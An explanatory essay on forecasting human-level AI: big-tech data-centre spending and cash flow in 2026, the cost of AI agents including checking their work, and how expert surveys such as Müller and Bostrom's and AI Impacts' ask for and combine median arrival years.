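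Investors can also rationally pay for something that will probably fail. Someone who sees a 5% chance that a $100 billion project will earn $10 trillion has an expected return of $500 billion. But this calculation can justify almost anything if the prize is large enough, and AI companies have a reason to exaggerate both the prize and the chance of winning it. Exaggeration doesn't support the claim that no one will pay, though, because investors pay more if they believe the exaggeration.

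### What companies spent in 2025 and 2026

The largest bills are for data centres, the buildings full of chips where companies train and run AI. Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft together spent over $210 billion on buildings and equipment in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier, according to Fitzgerald (2026) in *Follow the CAPEX*. Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*, relaying a Financial Times report, gives a slightly lower total of $207 billion, up from $113 billion.

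Not all of them can still cover this spending from their ordinary business. The table sets Fitzgerald's figures for what each company plans to spend in 2026 beside Finance.ua's figures for free cash flow, which is the money left after a company has paid its running costs and bought its equipment:

| Company | Planned spending on buildings and equipment, 2026 | Free cash flow, third quarter of 2026 |
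|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $220 billion | −$33.5 billion |
| Google (Alphabet) | $195–205 billion | −$9.1 billion |
| Meta | $135–145 billion | −$2.1 billion |
| Microsoft | $170 billion | +$18.6 billion |

A year earlier, Amazon, Google and Meta together had $36.4 billion left over in the same quarter.

These figures count against the claim that companies won't pay vast sums for AI. The four companies plan to spend $720–740 billion in a single year, far more than Dennett had in mind when he used the moon landings as an example of an absurd price. Yet that is less than 4% of Erdil's $20 trillion for remote work. A system that could do a tenth of that work for the same pay would bring in $2 trillion a year.

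The figures don't show that anyone has agreed to pay for human-level AI. Some of the equipment has nothing to do with AI, and much of the rest runs products that companies already sell. In Milmo's *‘We could hit a wall’*, a Guardian article from January 2026, the technology analyst Benedict Evans says that people can think generative AI is important without believing in AGI, because it will change advertising, search and software. He also thought the amounts were large but not outrageous, since the oil and gas industry spends about $600 billion a year on extraction. The four companies' planned spending for 2026 has since passed that figure.

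### Whether customers pay enough

Customers are spending more to rent computing power from cloud businesses. The Business Times reports that sales at Microsoft's cloud business, Azure, grew by 48% in a year to $33.2 billion a quarter, and that Google's cloud sales more than doubled. Finance.ua reports that Amazon's grew by 39% to $46 billion.

The companies that make the models have also grown quickly, from a low starting point. In 2019 OpenAI had no plan for making money. Merchant reports that in 2024 it projected annual revenue of $3.4 billion, and Anthropic projected $850 million. If their revenue grew at the rates Todd gives for the leading AI companies, it reached the low tens of billions by the end of 2025 and would pass $100 billion a year by the end of 2026. This growth wouldn't show that the companies are profitable, because a company can increase its revenue very fast by selling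 below cost.

As a rough calculation, suppose that the companies spend $740 billion on new data centres, that the equipment lasts five years and that they want a return of 10% a year. The equipment then has to bring in about $195 billion a year after running costs. If they spend the same amount every year, they will eventually have five years' worth of equipment in use, which will have to bring in almost $1 trillion a year.

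By comparison, Azure and Amazon's cloud business were together earning about $95 billion a year more in the third quarter of 2026 than a year earlier, before running costs. That is well short of $195 billion, but it leaves out Google's cloud business and any increase in advertising, and many of the chips bought in 2026 haven't had time to earn anything. Growth at the current rate could close the gap in a few years. A slowdown like the one Erdil expects would leave the companies with a lot of equipment they couldn't pay for.

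Some of the revenue also comes from other AI companies, which may be spending their investors' money. Milmo describes a deal in which OpenAI pays Nvidia for chips and Nvidia invests in OpenAI. Oracle, which sells computing power, has a $300 billion data-centre contract with OpenAI. Sales like these show that OpenAI's investors are willing to pay, but not that anybody outside the industry gets $300 billion worth of use from the result.

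Employers care about the price of a finished job, and the falling token prices that people often cite in response to worries about cost don't guarantee that a job gets cheaper. A model that charges $10 for a million tokens and uses 10,000 of them to answer a question costs ten cents. If the price drops to $1 but an AI agent uses two million tokens on a longer job, that job costs $2, or 20 times as much. Meta has had some experience of this with its new agent app, Muse, which it warned investors needs a huge amount of computing power, according to The Business Times.

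The agent may also fail, and someone has to notice. Let *m* be the cost of running the model for one attempt, *v* the cost of checking the result, and *p* the chance that the attempt succeeds. If the agent keeps trying until it succeeds, and the attempts are independent, the average cost of a finished job is:

(*m* + *v*) / *p*

Suppose that an AI agent's attempt at a job costs $2, a person paid $60 an hour takes ten minutes to check it, and half of the attempts succeed. Each attempt costs $12 with checking, so a finished job costs $24 on average, less than the $60 a person would charge to do it in an hour. If only one attempt in ten succeeds, the average rises to $120, and hiring the person is cheaper. With these figures, the agent has to succeed more than 20% of the time to be worth using.

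Most of that $24 pays the person who checks the work. Free tokens would only lower the cost to $20, while an agent that always succeeded and didn't need checking would do the job for $2. So AI could become much cheaper than people by becoming more reliable, even if the price of computing stopped falling. Tokens could also keep getting cheaper for years while jobs that are hard to check remain cheaper to give to people.

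### If the investors stop

The most plausible version of the cost argument is that companies will pay for a while and then run out of money or patience. They already rely more on outside money than they did a year ago. Amazon, Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle sold $218 billion of bonds in the first nine months of 2026, according to LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema* (2026). The article also cites a Bank of America estimate that the largest data-centre companies could spend up to $1.163 trillion in 2027, about $163 billion more than they would have available.

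A company can use its own profits to keep funding a project its shareholders dislike, at least for a time, but if it has to borrow, it also needs to convince lenders. Alphabet didn't cut its spending plans even when its shares had their largest fall ever after its results in October 2026, losing nearly $500 billion in market value.

Milmo quotes David Cahn, a partner at the investment firm Sequoia Capital, as writing that "nothing short of AGI" will justify the investments AI companies propose for the coming decade. If he is right, the funding depends on investors continuing to believe that AGI is coming. A disappointing year could make them less willing to invest, which would slow progress and disappoint them further.

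Evans is more optimistic about the industry, but his view supports the prospect of human-level AI less than it might seem to. If ordinary products justify the spending, companies can survive without AGI and can decide to stop at those products. For example, a company that makes plenty of money from better advertising has no obvious need to pay for a machine that can repair roofs.

Yoshua Bengio, one of the scientists behind modern AI, told Milmo that researchers might hit a problem they couldn't quickly solve, which could cause a real financial crash, but he thought progress was more likely to continue. David Bader, a data scientist at the New Jersey Institute of Technology, was more worried that companies were spending trillions on a design that might never lead to AGI, however large they made it. He compared this to trying to reach the moon with taller ladders.

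A crash would probably delay human-level AI, perhaps by a long time. Companies would cancel data centres, and researchers would lose their jobs or move to other work. But the published research would still exist. So would the buildings and, for a few years, the chips, and someone could buy these cheaply. The risk of a crash matters a lot to people whose median year for human-level AI is 2030, and less to those who already say 2060.

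It is much harder to argue from a crash that no one will ever pay for human-level AI. Suppose it would cost $10 trillion today, and better chips and methods reduce the price by 30% a year. After 20 years it would cost about $8 billion, less than the four largest spenders now spend in two weeks. If the price fell by 10% a year, it would take about 68 years to reach the same level. The price could also stop falling, especially if companies stopped investing in better chips. But the claim that no one will *ever* pay requires the price to stay too high for every government, company and billionaire in every future decade.

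Dennett knew that judgements like this can go out of date. In 1994 he used *Schindler's List* as an example of a film that nobody could in practice have made entirely by computer animation, though every frame was only a grid of grey dots. He wrote that Walt Disney's animators couldn't have made a cartoon that looked like real life, and that computer animators couldn't either, "but perhaps only for the time being".

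### Jobs that may never be worth automating

Even if machines become better than people at every job, people might keep some jobs because using the machines for other work is more profitable. Suppose a company could use an hour of chip time either to do legal work that sells for $100 or to replace a worker who costs $15. If chips are scarce, the company will sell the legal work and keep the worker. Economists call this comparative advantage.

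It protects the jobs only while chips are scarce, though. If an extra hour of chip time costs $2 to provide, chipmakers and data-centre owners have good reason to provide more until nobody will pay $15 for it. In the meantime, whether the machine counts as cheaper than the worker depends on whether a forecaster uses the hour's $2 cost or its $100 price. Grace and colleagues' wording doesn't specify which.

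Other jobs are too rare to repay the cost of adapting a machine to them. If only three people in the world restored a certain type of church organ, and a machine could save $50,000 a year on each of them, it would take 33 years to recover a $5 million cost of teaching the machine the job, even without interest. No sensible company would spend the money, so the restorers would keep their jobs. That would delay HLMI, which has to do *every* task more cheaply than people.

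How much later depends on how the machine learns. If engineers have to collect data and build tests for each rare job, the last few jobs could remain unautomated for decades after machines have taken over most work. If the machine can learn as an apprentice would, by spending a few months in the workshop watching the restorers and trying things, the cost might fall from $5 million to $50,000, and the job would be worth automating.

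## How experts are asked for a median year

Kokotajlo, Erdil and Amodei each chose what to forecast and how to phrase it, so their dates are hard to compare. A survey avoids this by asking everyone the same question. Most later surveys have followed the one Müller and Bostrom wrote in 2012.

### Müller and Bostrom's question, step by step

They first had to decide whose opinion to ask for, and they chose four groups:

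| Group | Invited | Responses | Share of all responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| People at a 2011 conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 88 | 43 | 25% |
| People at two 2012 conferences on AGI | 111 | 72 | 42% |
| Members of the Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence | About 250 | 26 | 15% |
| The 100 most cited living authors in AI | 100 | 29 | 17% |

People from the AGI conferences were a fifth of those invited but gave more than two fifths of the responses. They had chosen to attend a meeting about building general AI, so they were probably more hopeful about it than most of their colleagues. Müller and Bostrom also worried that people who thought HLMI was unlikely or a confused idea would ignore the questionnaire. They wrote personally to 28 people who hadn't replied and got three more responses, too few to tell whether this had happened.

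AI Impacts defines its experts by their publications. For the 2023 survey, Grace and colleagues wrote to everyone they could find who had published at six leading AI venues the year before. They kept the invitation vague so that people with strong views about the future of AI wouldn't be especially likely to accept. They also offered $50, after a trial in which payment substantially raised the response rate. Even so, only 15% of the people they reached took part, and researchers in industry were clearly less likely to take part than those in universities.

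The next step is to define the event. Müller and Bostrom defined HLMI at the top of their form, but one expert still replied that he or she couldn't tell what a "typical human" was. Some events are easier to define. The Forecasting Research Institute has asked its panel when an AI will succeed 80% of the time at software tasks that take a human expert at least eight hours. Anyone with the right set of tasks can check whether this has happened, but forecasting it is not the same as forecasting human-level AI.

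Before asking for any dates, Müller and Bostrom asked which research approaches might contribute most to HLMI. They wanted people to think about what building it would involve before guessing when it would happen.

The main question then began with an instruction to "assume that human scientific activity continues without major negative disruption". Without it, a respondent who expected a nuclear war in 2040 might give a later date than a colleague with the same opinion of AI. An earlier survey by Anders Sandberg and Bostrom had used the narrower assumption that no global catastrophe would halt progress.

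Müller and Bostrom asked respondents by what year they would see "a (10% / 50% / 90%) probability for such HLMI to exist". For each probability, respondents chose a year between 2012 and 5000 or ticked "never".

Suppose someone chose 2030, 2050 and 2110. Her median year is 2050. The other two years show how unsure she is, since she sees a one-in-ten chance that HLMI arrives by 2030 and the same chance that it hasn't arrived by the end of 2110.

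The probabilities also make clear what kind of date the expert is giving. At the AI@50 conference in 2006, the organisers asked for the *earliest* date at which machines could simulate every aspect of human intelligence, and offered answers such as "Between 26 and 50 years". A participant who saw a 10% chance within 25 years and a 50% chance within 80 couldn't know which date the organisers wanted.

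### Giving people the years and asking for the probabilities

Müller and Bostrom's question is a fixed-probability question, because it names the probabilities and asks for the years. A fixed-year question does the reverse. AI Impacts gives half of its respondents one type and half the other. Those who get fixed-year questions state the chance that HLMI will exist within 10, 20 and 40 years. (For most other questions the last figure is 50 years. The 40 was a mistake in the 2016 survey, and AI Impacts kept it so that it could compare results.)

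In principle, it shouldn't matter which type a person gets. The respondent who answered 2030, 2050 and 2110 should say 10%, 50% and 90% if asked about those years. Grace, Salvatier and colleagues (2017), in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, describe the two types as logically equivalent because the answers to both are points on the same curve. But people answer them differently. In AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016), people asked when there would be a 50% chance of HLMI gave a median answer of 40 years, while people asked for the chance of HLMI within 40 years gave a median answer of only 30%. Nobody has established which type produces better forecasts, so AI Impacts combines them.

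Fixed-year questions suit people who doubt that human-level AI will ever arrive. Someone who thinks the chance of it ever arriving is no more than 40% can't name a year when it reaches 50%, but she can answer 10%, 20% and 30% for the three periods.

They are also easy to misread. The chance of arrival within 20 years includes the chance of arrival within ten, so the figures can't go down as the period gets longer. A respondent who thinks the form wants separate chances for separate periods might write 50%, 30% and 20%. In 2023 about 200 participants gave falling probabilities at least once, and Grace and colleagues removed those answers. If the same respondent expected later arrival, she might write 20%, 30% and 50%. That answer would look sensible, but the survey would record a 50% chance of HLMI within 40 years when she meant 100%. Grace and colleagues therefore also removed answers that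 added up to exactly 100% from anyone who had given falling probabilities elsewhere. They could not detect the mistake in someone who made it consistently but always gave rising figures.

AI Impacts' fixed-probability questions ask for a number of years from now, but some respondents typed a calendar year instead. If a respondent entered 2033, Grace and colleagues changed it to 10. They did this for every number between 2000 and 3000, so an answer that meant 2,500 years from now would have been changed to 477.

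### From three answers to a curve

To combine the two types of question, AI Impacts needs each person's probability for every year, not just three of them. Grace and colleagues estimate the rest by fitting a gamma distribution, a standard family of curves for waiting times. If *t* is the number of years from now, the curve is:

*F*(*t*) = (1/Γ(*k*)) ∫ *x*^(*k*−1) *e*^(−*x*) d*x*, with *x* running from 0 to *t*/*θ*

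The number *k* controls the shape of the curve, and *θ* stretches it over a longer or shorter time. Γ(*k*) is a constant that makes the curve level off at 100%. A computer tries different values of *k* and *θ* to find the curve with the smallest sum of squared gaps between its probabilities and those in the person's three answers.

Suppose an expert gives a 10% chance within 5 years, 50% within 20 and 90% within 50. With *k* at about 1.6 and *θ* at about 15.7, the curve gives 9%, 50% and 89% for the same periods.

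A gamma curve has only two adjustable numbers, so it usually can't pass exactly through all three of a respondent's answers. Adamczewski found that when the answers don't suit the curve, the method tends to match two of them and miss the third. One respondent gave one milestone (HLMI or another) a 90% chance of arriving within 150 years, but the fitted curve gave it 99.98%. Adamczewski prefers flexible curves that pass through all three points, although he found that using them makes little difference to the combined forecast.

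A gamma curve also has to reach 100% eventually, so the fit gives a median year even to an expert who thinks human-level AI will probably never arrive. If she answers 10%, 20% and 30% for 10, 20 and 40 years, the fitted curve passes 50% in less than a century, even if she believes that the probability will never exceed 40%.

Grace and colleagues then average everyone's curves year by year. If three people's curves give HLMI a 2%, 5% and 80% chance by 2040, the average for 2040 is 29%. The headline date is the year in which the average reaches 50%. AI Impacts calls the averaged curve the "aggregate forecast" in its *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023).

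This date is not the group median, which is the middle value when people's own median years are put in order. The averaged curve also doesn't describe a typical respondent. In the example, one confident person raises the average to 29%, while the middle person says 5%. Adamczewski instead uses the middle probability for each year, partly for convenience, because taking the middle year for each probability gives the same result. He has very little confidence that this is better than averaging.

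Some forecasters prefer to average odds, because an ordinary average barely distinguishes between small probabilities. If one person says 10% and another says 1%, the ordinary average is 5.5%. If the second person says 0.1% instead, it only falls to 5.05%. To average the odds of two people, forecasters turn each probability *p* into odds, *p*/(1 − *p*), multiply the two odds together and take the square root. Converted back to a probability, the result is about 3.2% in the first case and 1.0% in the second. But one person who says 0% would bring the whole group's answer down to 0%, whatever the others thought. Adamczewski couldn't use this method on the AI Impacts data because, for almost any year, many of the fitted curves were practically at 0% or 100%.

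### Five experts, one of whom says "never"

Suppose five experts give these as their 50% years: 2030, 2035, 2050, 2090 and "never". The group's answer depends on what the survey's authors do with the fifth expert:

| What happens to "never" | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| Left out | 2042.5 | About 2051 |
| Ranked after every year | 2050 | None |
| Replaced by the latest year anyone else gave | 2050 | 2059 |
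| Replaced by 100 million years from now | 2050 | About 20 million years from now |

If "never" is included, the median is the third of the five answers, 2050. If it is left out, the median of the remaining four is halfway between 2035 and 2050. The group then seems to expect human-level AI seven and a half years sooner because the median excludes the answer of someone who doubted that it would come at all.

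Ranking "never" last makes sense because a median uses only the order of the answers. An expert who said 2091, 5000 or "never" would have the same effect on it. A mean needs a number for each person, so a researcher would have to replace "never" with one, and a large enough number would determine the mean almost completely.

The main surveys each treat "never" answers differently. Müller and Bostrom left them out when calculating the median. If everyone else gave a year, ranking the "never" answers last would have moved the median just three and a half places later in the ordered list of answers for the year with a 50% chance of human-level AI, and 14 places for the year with a 90% chance.

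In AI Impacts' 2022 survey, Grace and colleagues replaced "never" with the latest year that any other respondent had given. This keeps the doubters at the end of the list, but it counts them as predicting something they said wouldn't happen. In 2023 the researchers used 100 million years instead, and they report that the exact number didn't affect their results.

Answers of "never" would have affected the results if the survey had averaged the years. Half of the people who got the question on full automation of labour gave the number of years until it had a 50% chance of happening. Their median answer was 70 years, but Adamczewski calculates that the mean was about 784,000. Three answers of "never" out of nearly 400 would be enough to produce a mean that large.

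Averaging probabilities avoids the difficulty, because an expert who literally means "never" gives a probability of 0% for every year. Suppose five experts put the chance of arrival by 2050 at 90%, 80%, 50%, 20% and 0%. The average is 48%, with all five counted equally. But as long as the fifth expert stays at 0%, the average can't rise above 80%, even if the other four are certain, so the group would have a year for a 50% chance of arrival but none for a 90% chance.

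If the only alternative to giving a year on a form is a "never" box, the answers don't show which experts put the chance of human-level AI at 0%. An expert who thinks there is a 49% chance that it will ever arrive also has to tick "never" when asked for the year by which the chance reaches 50%.

### How far has a field come, and how long did it take?

The economist Robin Hanson doubts that asking researchers directly for a date works. In AI Impacts' 2019 interview *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, he says that people tend to answer 40 or 50 years when asked about AI in general, but give different answers when asked about people losing their jobs. He thinks people are overconfident about distant, abstract events because they ignore the messy details. Experienced researchers should know more about the progress they have seen in their own area.

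AI Impacts therefore also asks an indirect question, based on Hanson's method. AI Impacts asked each researcher to name the area of AI they had worked in longest, say how many years they had worked in it, and consider three levels of progress:

- A, where the area was when they started
- B, where it is now
- C, where it would have to be for software to have "roughly human level abilities at the tasks studied in this area"

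The researcher then estimated how much of the distance from A to C the area had covered. If it covered a fraction *f* in *T* years and continues at the same rate, the whole distance takes *T*/*f* years and the time left is:

*T*/*f* − *T*

If someone has worked on speech recognition for ten years and thinks it has come 20% of the way in that time, the whole distance would take 50 years at that rate, leaving 40 more. Grace and colleagues give only the first step of this calculation, *T*/*f*, and don't mention subtracting the years already worked. Some of the 19 years they report may therefore have already passed.

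When *f* is small, a small change in it changes the forecast a lot. After ten years of work, an estimate of 10% gives a forecast of 90 more years, and 5% gives 190. In 2023 three respondents answered 0%, which would have required dividing by zero. Grace and colleagues replaced those answers with a tiny number that would give a forecast of about a trillion years for someone with ten years in the field. Forecasts that long would have distorted a mean, but they did no harm because the reported figure was a median.

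The method also assumes a steady pace, and most researchers say their area has sped up. AI Impacts asks whether progress was faster in the first or second half of their time in the area, but doesn't ask how much faster. Suppose speech recognition covered 5% of the distance in the first five years and 15% in the next five. At the average pace of 2% a year, the remaining 80% would take 40 years. At the more recent pace of 3% a year, it would take about 27, and less if progress keeps speeding up.

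Even a perfect forecast for every area wouldn't give a date for HLMI. Some areas are defined by what the software does, such as recognising speech, and others by how it works, such as reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error). Machines might do every human task with two or three very successful methods, even if dozens of others had made no progress. All the existing areas could also reach human level and still leave out tasks that no one studies. Grace and colleagues accept that no particular share of areas has to reach human level before HLMI arrives. They use the results only as a rough check on the direct answers, since it would be odd if most researchers expected their own area to reach human level much earlier or later than AI as a whole.

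The largest uncertainty is about C. Hanson recalls that in the 1960s, people thought a machine that could play chess could do anything. A researcher who believed that would have said AI was most of the way to human level as soon as chess programs became good. Someone who has worked in an area for 20 years knows what it has achieved, but may be no better than anyone else at guessing what is left to do.

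### "If it happens at all, when?"

A forecaster might give human-level AI an 80% chance of arriving before 2100 and, if it does, a median arrival year of 2050. That forecaster is giving it only a 40% chance of arriving by 2050, which is half of 80%.

To find her overall probability for any year before 2100, multiply the conditional probability by 0.8. With invented figures for the other years, her forecast might be:

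| Arrival by | If it arrives before 2100 | Overall |
|---|---|---|
| 2040 | 30% | 24% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2058 | 62.5% | 50% |
| 2070 | 80% | 64% |
| The end of 2099 | 100% | 80% |

Her overall median is 2058, when the conditional curve reaches 62.5%. If she gave arrival before 2100 a probability of *p*, her median would be the year the curve reaches 0.5/*p*, which is about 83% when *p* is 60%. If *p* is below 50%, her median cannot fall before 2100, and she may not have one.

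A conditional median also depends on the cut-off. Suppose this forecaster gives a 90% chance of arrival before 2200. If asked for her median year assuming arrival before 2200, she should give the year in which her overall chance reaches 45%, which is about 2054. Her answer changes by four years even though her beliefs are the same.

Müller and Bostrom asked respondents to give dates on the assumption that nothing would seriously disrupt science. Someone who thinks a world war might stop AI research for decades should therefore give an earlier date than the one she expects.

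This arithmetic works for one person, but it can go wrong with group medians. Suppose a survey publishes its panel's median chance of AGI before 2100 and, separately, the median chance of AGI by 2050 if it arrives before 2100. It is tempting to multiply these together as if one person had given both. Imagine three panellists:

| Panellist | Chance before 2100 | Chance by 2050, if before 2100 | Overall chance by 2050 |
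|---|---|---|---|
| Carla | 100% | 20% | 20% |
| Dev | 80% | 50% | 40% |
| Elena | 30% | 90% | 27% |

The median answers to the two questions are 80% and 50%, which multiply to 40%, but the median of the three overall chances is 27%. Multiplying the medians gives the wrong result because Carla is sure AGI will come but expects it late, while Elena doubts it will come this century but thinks it will come soon if it does.

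Multiplying the two published medians would give the right answer if the panellists who were most confident that AGI would arrive also expected it soonest, and the rest followed in the same order. The medians alone don't show whether the answers were ordered this way. Multiplying each person's own answers first and then taking the median avoids the problem.

### Asking one person

Even an informal question to a colleague about when human-level AI will arrive should start with a definition. Someone asked "When will we have AGI?" could answer about chatbots, desk work or robots that fix roofs. It is better to ask when machines will be able to do every task that people are paid for, at a lower cost, and to say whether the answer should allow for a war or a ban.

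The next question is how likely it is that human-level AI will ever arrive. If the expert says "never", it helps to ask whether she means 0% or just that it's unlikely. If she says 40%, there is no point in asking for her median year, although she can still say when it would probably arrive if it does.

The next step is to ask the expert for her probability at several dates, including a distant one. If she hears only 2030, 2035 and 2040, she might assume that a sensible answer has to fall in that range. Her probabilities shouldn't go down as the dates get later, and none should be higher than the chance she gave of human-level AI ever arriving.

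Suppose an expert first says she expects human-level AI in about 2040. She later gives it a 90% chance of ever arriving, with a 5% chance by 2030, 30% by 2040, 55% by 2060 and 80% by 2100. These probabilities put her median in the mid-2050s, about 15 years later than the date she first gave. She may have meant that 2040 was the single most likely time, or been thinking of office work when she gave that date. She may also never have compared the date with her probabilities.

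A researcher with thousands of forms has to average over contradictions like this one, but in a conversation an interviewer can point them out and let the expert decide which answer to change. To help her decide, the interviewer can offer an imaginary prize and ask whether she would rather win it if human-level AI arrives by 2055 or if it doesn't. If she prefers the first, her median is earlier than 2055, and if she prefers the second, it is later. The interviewer can then adjust the year until she has no preference, and that year is her median.

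Recording the answer as a calendar year, along with the definition used and the date of the conversation, makes it easier to see whether a forecast has changed. An expert who says "in about twenty years" in both 2026 and 2030 will sound consistent, but her forecast will have moved from 2046 to 2050.

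## What experts have answered, and how wording changes the answer

AI Impacts has asked AI researchers the same question about HLMI four times since 2016. Their combined forecast gave a 50% chance of HLMI by 2061 in the first survey and by 2042 in the last, so the wait fell from 45 years to 18. Eight years of that drop are time that passed between the two surveys, and the other 19 come from a change of opinion.

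Researchers gave the latest answers in December 2024, but AI Impacts didn't publish them until September 2026, in *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. These dates come from a Hungarian news report, Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026).

Other surveys have asked for similar dates. *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (Walsh, 2018) uses Müller and Bostrom's definition of HLMI. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022) defines HLMI as machines that can together do more than 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do them in 2019. The Forecasting Research Institute ran a forecasting tournament in 2022, which Rose Hadshar wrote up with the Institute.

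| Survey | Answers collected | Who answered | Responses (response rate) | What has to exist | 50% year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Müller and Bostrom | November 2012 to May 2013 | Four groups of experts | 170 (31%) | A machine that does most professions as well as a typical human | 2040 |
| AI Impacts 2016 | 2016 | Authors at NeurIPS and ICML | 352 (21%) | Machines that do every task better and more cheaply | 2061 |
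| Walsh | Early 2017 | AI researchers; robotics researchers | 200; 101 | As for Müller and Bostrom | 2061; 2065 |
| Zhang and colleagues | Late 2019 | Authors at NeurIPS and ICML | 524 (17%) | Machines that do over 90% of economically relevant tasks | 2060 |
| AI Impacts 2022 | June to August 2022 | Authors at NeurIPS and ICML | 738 (17%) | As in 2016 | 2060 |
| Forecasting Research Institute's tournament | Up to October 2022 | Experts; superforecasters | 23–24; 32–34 | One system that passes four tests | 2046; 2060 |
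| AI Impacts 2023 | October 2023 | Authors at six leading venues | 2,778 (15%) | As in 2016 | 2047 |
| AI Impacts 2024 | December 2024 | Authors at the same six venues | 2,052, of which 1,580 analysed (10%) | As in 2016 | 2042 |
| Forecasting Research Institute's panel | April to May 2026 | Experts; superforecasters | Standing panel | A system that does nearly all non-physical work | 2050; 2047 (both if before 2100) |

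The early date for 2013 in the last column mostly reflects who answered, rather than experts losing confidence between 2013 and 2016. In Müller and Bostrom's survey, the median was 2050 for both the most cited authors and the members of the Greek association, and 2048 for people from the conference on the philosophy of AI. Only people from the AGI conferences had a median of 2040, but they supplied 42% of the responses, and the overall median was also 2040.

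Walsh's result supports the same conclusion. He asked AI researchers in general about Müller and Bostrom's loose definition, a machine that can do most professions, and got 2061. AI Impacts had just got the same year for a machine that can do *every* task, and more cheaply than people. The first machine should arrive sooner than the second, so many respondents probably don't pay close attention to the wording of a definition.

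The move from 2060 to 2047 is harder to explain away. ChatGPT came out between those two surveys. AI Impacts also invited authors from four more venues to the second survey, but Grace and colleagues found that the newcomers' opinions were similar to those of authors from the original two. The 2023 respondents gave HLMI a 10% chance of arriving by 2027.

### All tasks by 2047, all occupations by 2116

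The largest effect of wording in any of these surveys is the gap between AI Impacts' two descriptions of human-level AI. It has appeared every time:

| Survey | 50% year for every task (HLMI) | 50% year for every occupation (full automation of labour) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

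If machines can do every task, they can presumably carry out every occupation. The condition in the question about occupations is even slightly easier to meet, because an occupation counts as soon as somebody could build a machine to do it, even if nobody has.

In 2023, 1,714 people gave dates for tasks and 774 gave dates for occupations. AI Impacts assigned the questions at random, so the two groups should have held similar opinions.

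Grace and colleagues mention several differences between the two questions that could matter. Only respondents forecasting HLMI had to assume that science would continue without major disruption. That should make their dates earlier, but probably not by 69 years. Suppose full automation would have an 80% chance of arriving by 2116 without any disruption. For that chance to fall to 50%, respondents would have to believe there was a 37.5% chance that something would permanently stop the research before then.

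The order of the questions seems a better explanation. Before forecasting full automation, respondents estimated when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers. They then named an occupation they thought would be among the last to be automated and estimated a date for it. Someone who has just said that machines won't replace judges until 2150 can't consistently predict full automation by 2050. Respondents who were asked about tasks had no such list, so they may have pictured ordinary tasks without considering which would be hardest.

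AI Impacts could test this by asking some people about full automation without the list, and others about HLMI after having them name the hardest task they can think of. If the gap came from the order of the questions, most of it should disappear.

People may also think that an occupation is more than its tasks. A head teacher writes reports and plans timetables, but she also takes responsibility when something goes wrong. Respondents were told to ignore any advantage that comes purely from being human, but that may be hard when thinking about a whole job.

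The method of combining answers probably widens the gap. The two 2023 forecasts reach 10% only ten years apart, in 2027 and 2037. They separate later because AI Impacts averages everyone's probabilities. Suppose 40% of respondents think some occupation won't be automated for centuries, so their probabilities for full automation stay close to zero. The average then can't reach 50% until the other 60% are, on average, 83% sure that full automation has arrived.

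The trend is still meaningful because AI Impacts kept the wording the same. Between 2022 and 2024, the date for tasks moved 18 years earlier and the date for occupations moved 66 years earlier. From 2016 to 2022, however, the date for tasks hardly changed, while the date for occupations moved 28 years later.

A newspaper that reports only one of the two dates, 2042 or 2098, is choosing which question to rely on. If it reports only the later date, it could describe the same researchers as expecting little to happen this century.

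### Naming the year or naming the probability

Grace and colleagues also found a large gap between people who were asked about the same event in different ways. In 2023, some were given probabilities and asked for years (fixed-probability questions), and their combined forecast reached 50% after 17 years, in about 2040. Others were given years and asked for probabilities (fixed-year questions), and their combined forecast reached 50% after 34 years, in about 2057.

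The fixed-year questions have produced later forecasts than the fixed-probability questions in all of AI Impacts' surveys from 2016 to 2023. Nobody has established why. One possibility is that asking for the year with a 90% chance of HLMI encourages people to assume it will come, while asking for the chance within ten years doesn't. People with no strong opinion may also answer the ten-year question with a small number because it feels cautious.

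This 17-year gap is larger than the 13 years by which the combined forecast moved between 2022 and 2023. Comparing a survey of one type with a survey of the other could therefore suggest a large change of opinion that never happened. AI Impacts avoided this by using both types each time. Even the later of the two 2023 forecasts, at 34 years away, was sooner than the combined 2022 forecast of 37 years.

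Müller and Bostrom asked only for years, which in AI Impacts' surveys produces earlier dates than asking for probabilities. If they had named the years and asked for the probabilities, the answers might well have implied later dates.

Wording doesn't always matter this much. AI Impacts' *FAQ* points out that in 2023, four different questions about whether advanced AI would cause human extinction or something similar got much the same answer. The median was 5% for three of them and 10% for the fourth.

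### One tournament, several kinds of advanced AI

The 2022 tournament lasted four months and had 169 participants: 80 superforecasters and 89 experts. The Institute rewarded them for accurate forecasts and for explanations that helped other people forecast better. They worked in teams and could change their answers after hearing each other's arguments. In most surveys, people answer alone after a few minutes' thought, so the tournament's answers ought to be more considered.

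One question asked when a single AI system would pass four tests. It had to:

- hold a two-hour conversation with judges who were trying to expose it as a machine;
- answer questions well across many subjects;
- solve programming problems of the kind that companies set in job interviews;
- learn the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* from no more than 100 hours of play.

The superforecasters' median was 2060 and the experts' was 2046. Both groups were very unsure. The superforecasters' 90% range ran from 2035 to 2120, and the experts' from 2029 to 2097.

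Such a system would be impressive, but it might be unable to run a shop or look after a child. Hadshar also gives the participants' answers about other kinds of advanced AI. Some come from a questionnaire that the Institute sent out after the tournament:

| Event | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| The philosopher Nick Bostrom says that AGI exists, by 2050 | 20.5% | 45.5% |
| Bostrom says that AGI exists, by 2100 | 74.8% | 85% |
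| Cheap AI can fully replace human labour, or changes the world as much as if it could, by 2070 | 13% | 25% |
| The world economy is more than 15% larger than in any earlier year, by 2070 | 3.8% | 16% |

The experts gave a 45.5% chance that Bostrom would announce AGI by 2050, but only a 25% chance that AI could replace human labour twenty years after that. Someone could consistently give both answers if she thought Bostrom would use "AGI" for something much less capable than a replacement for workers, such as a machine that reasons well about any subject but can't do physical work such as bricklaying.

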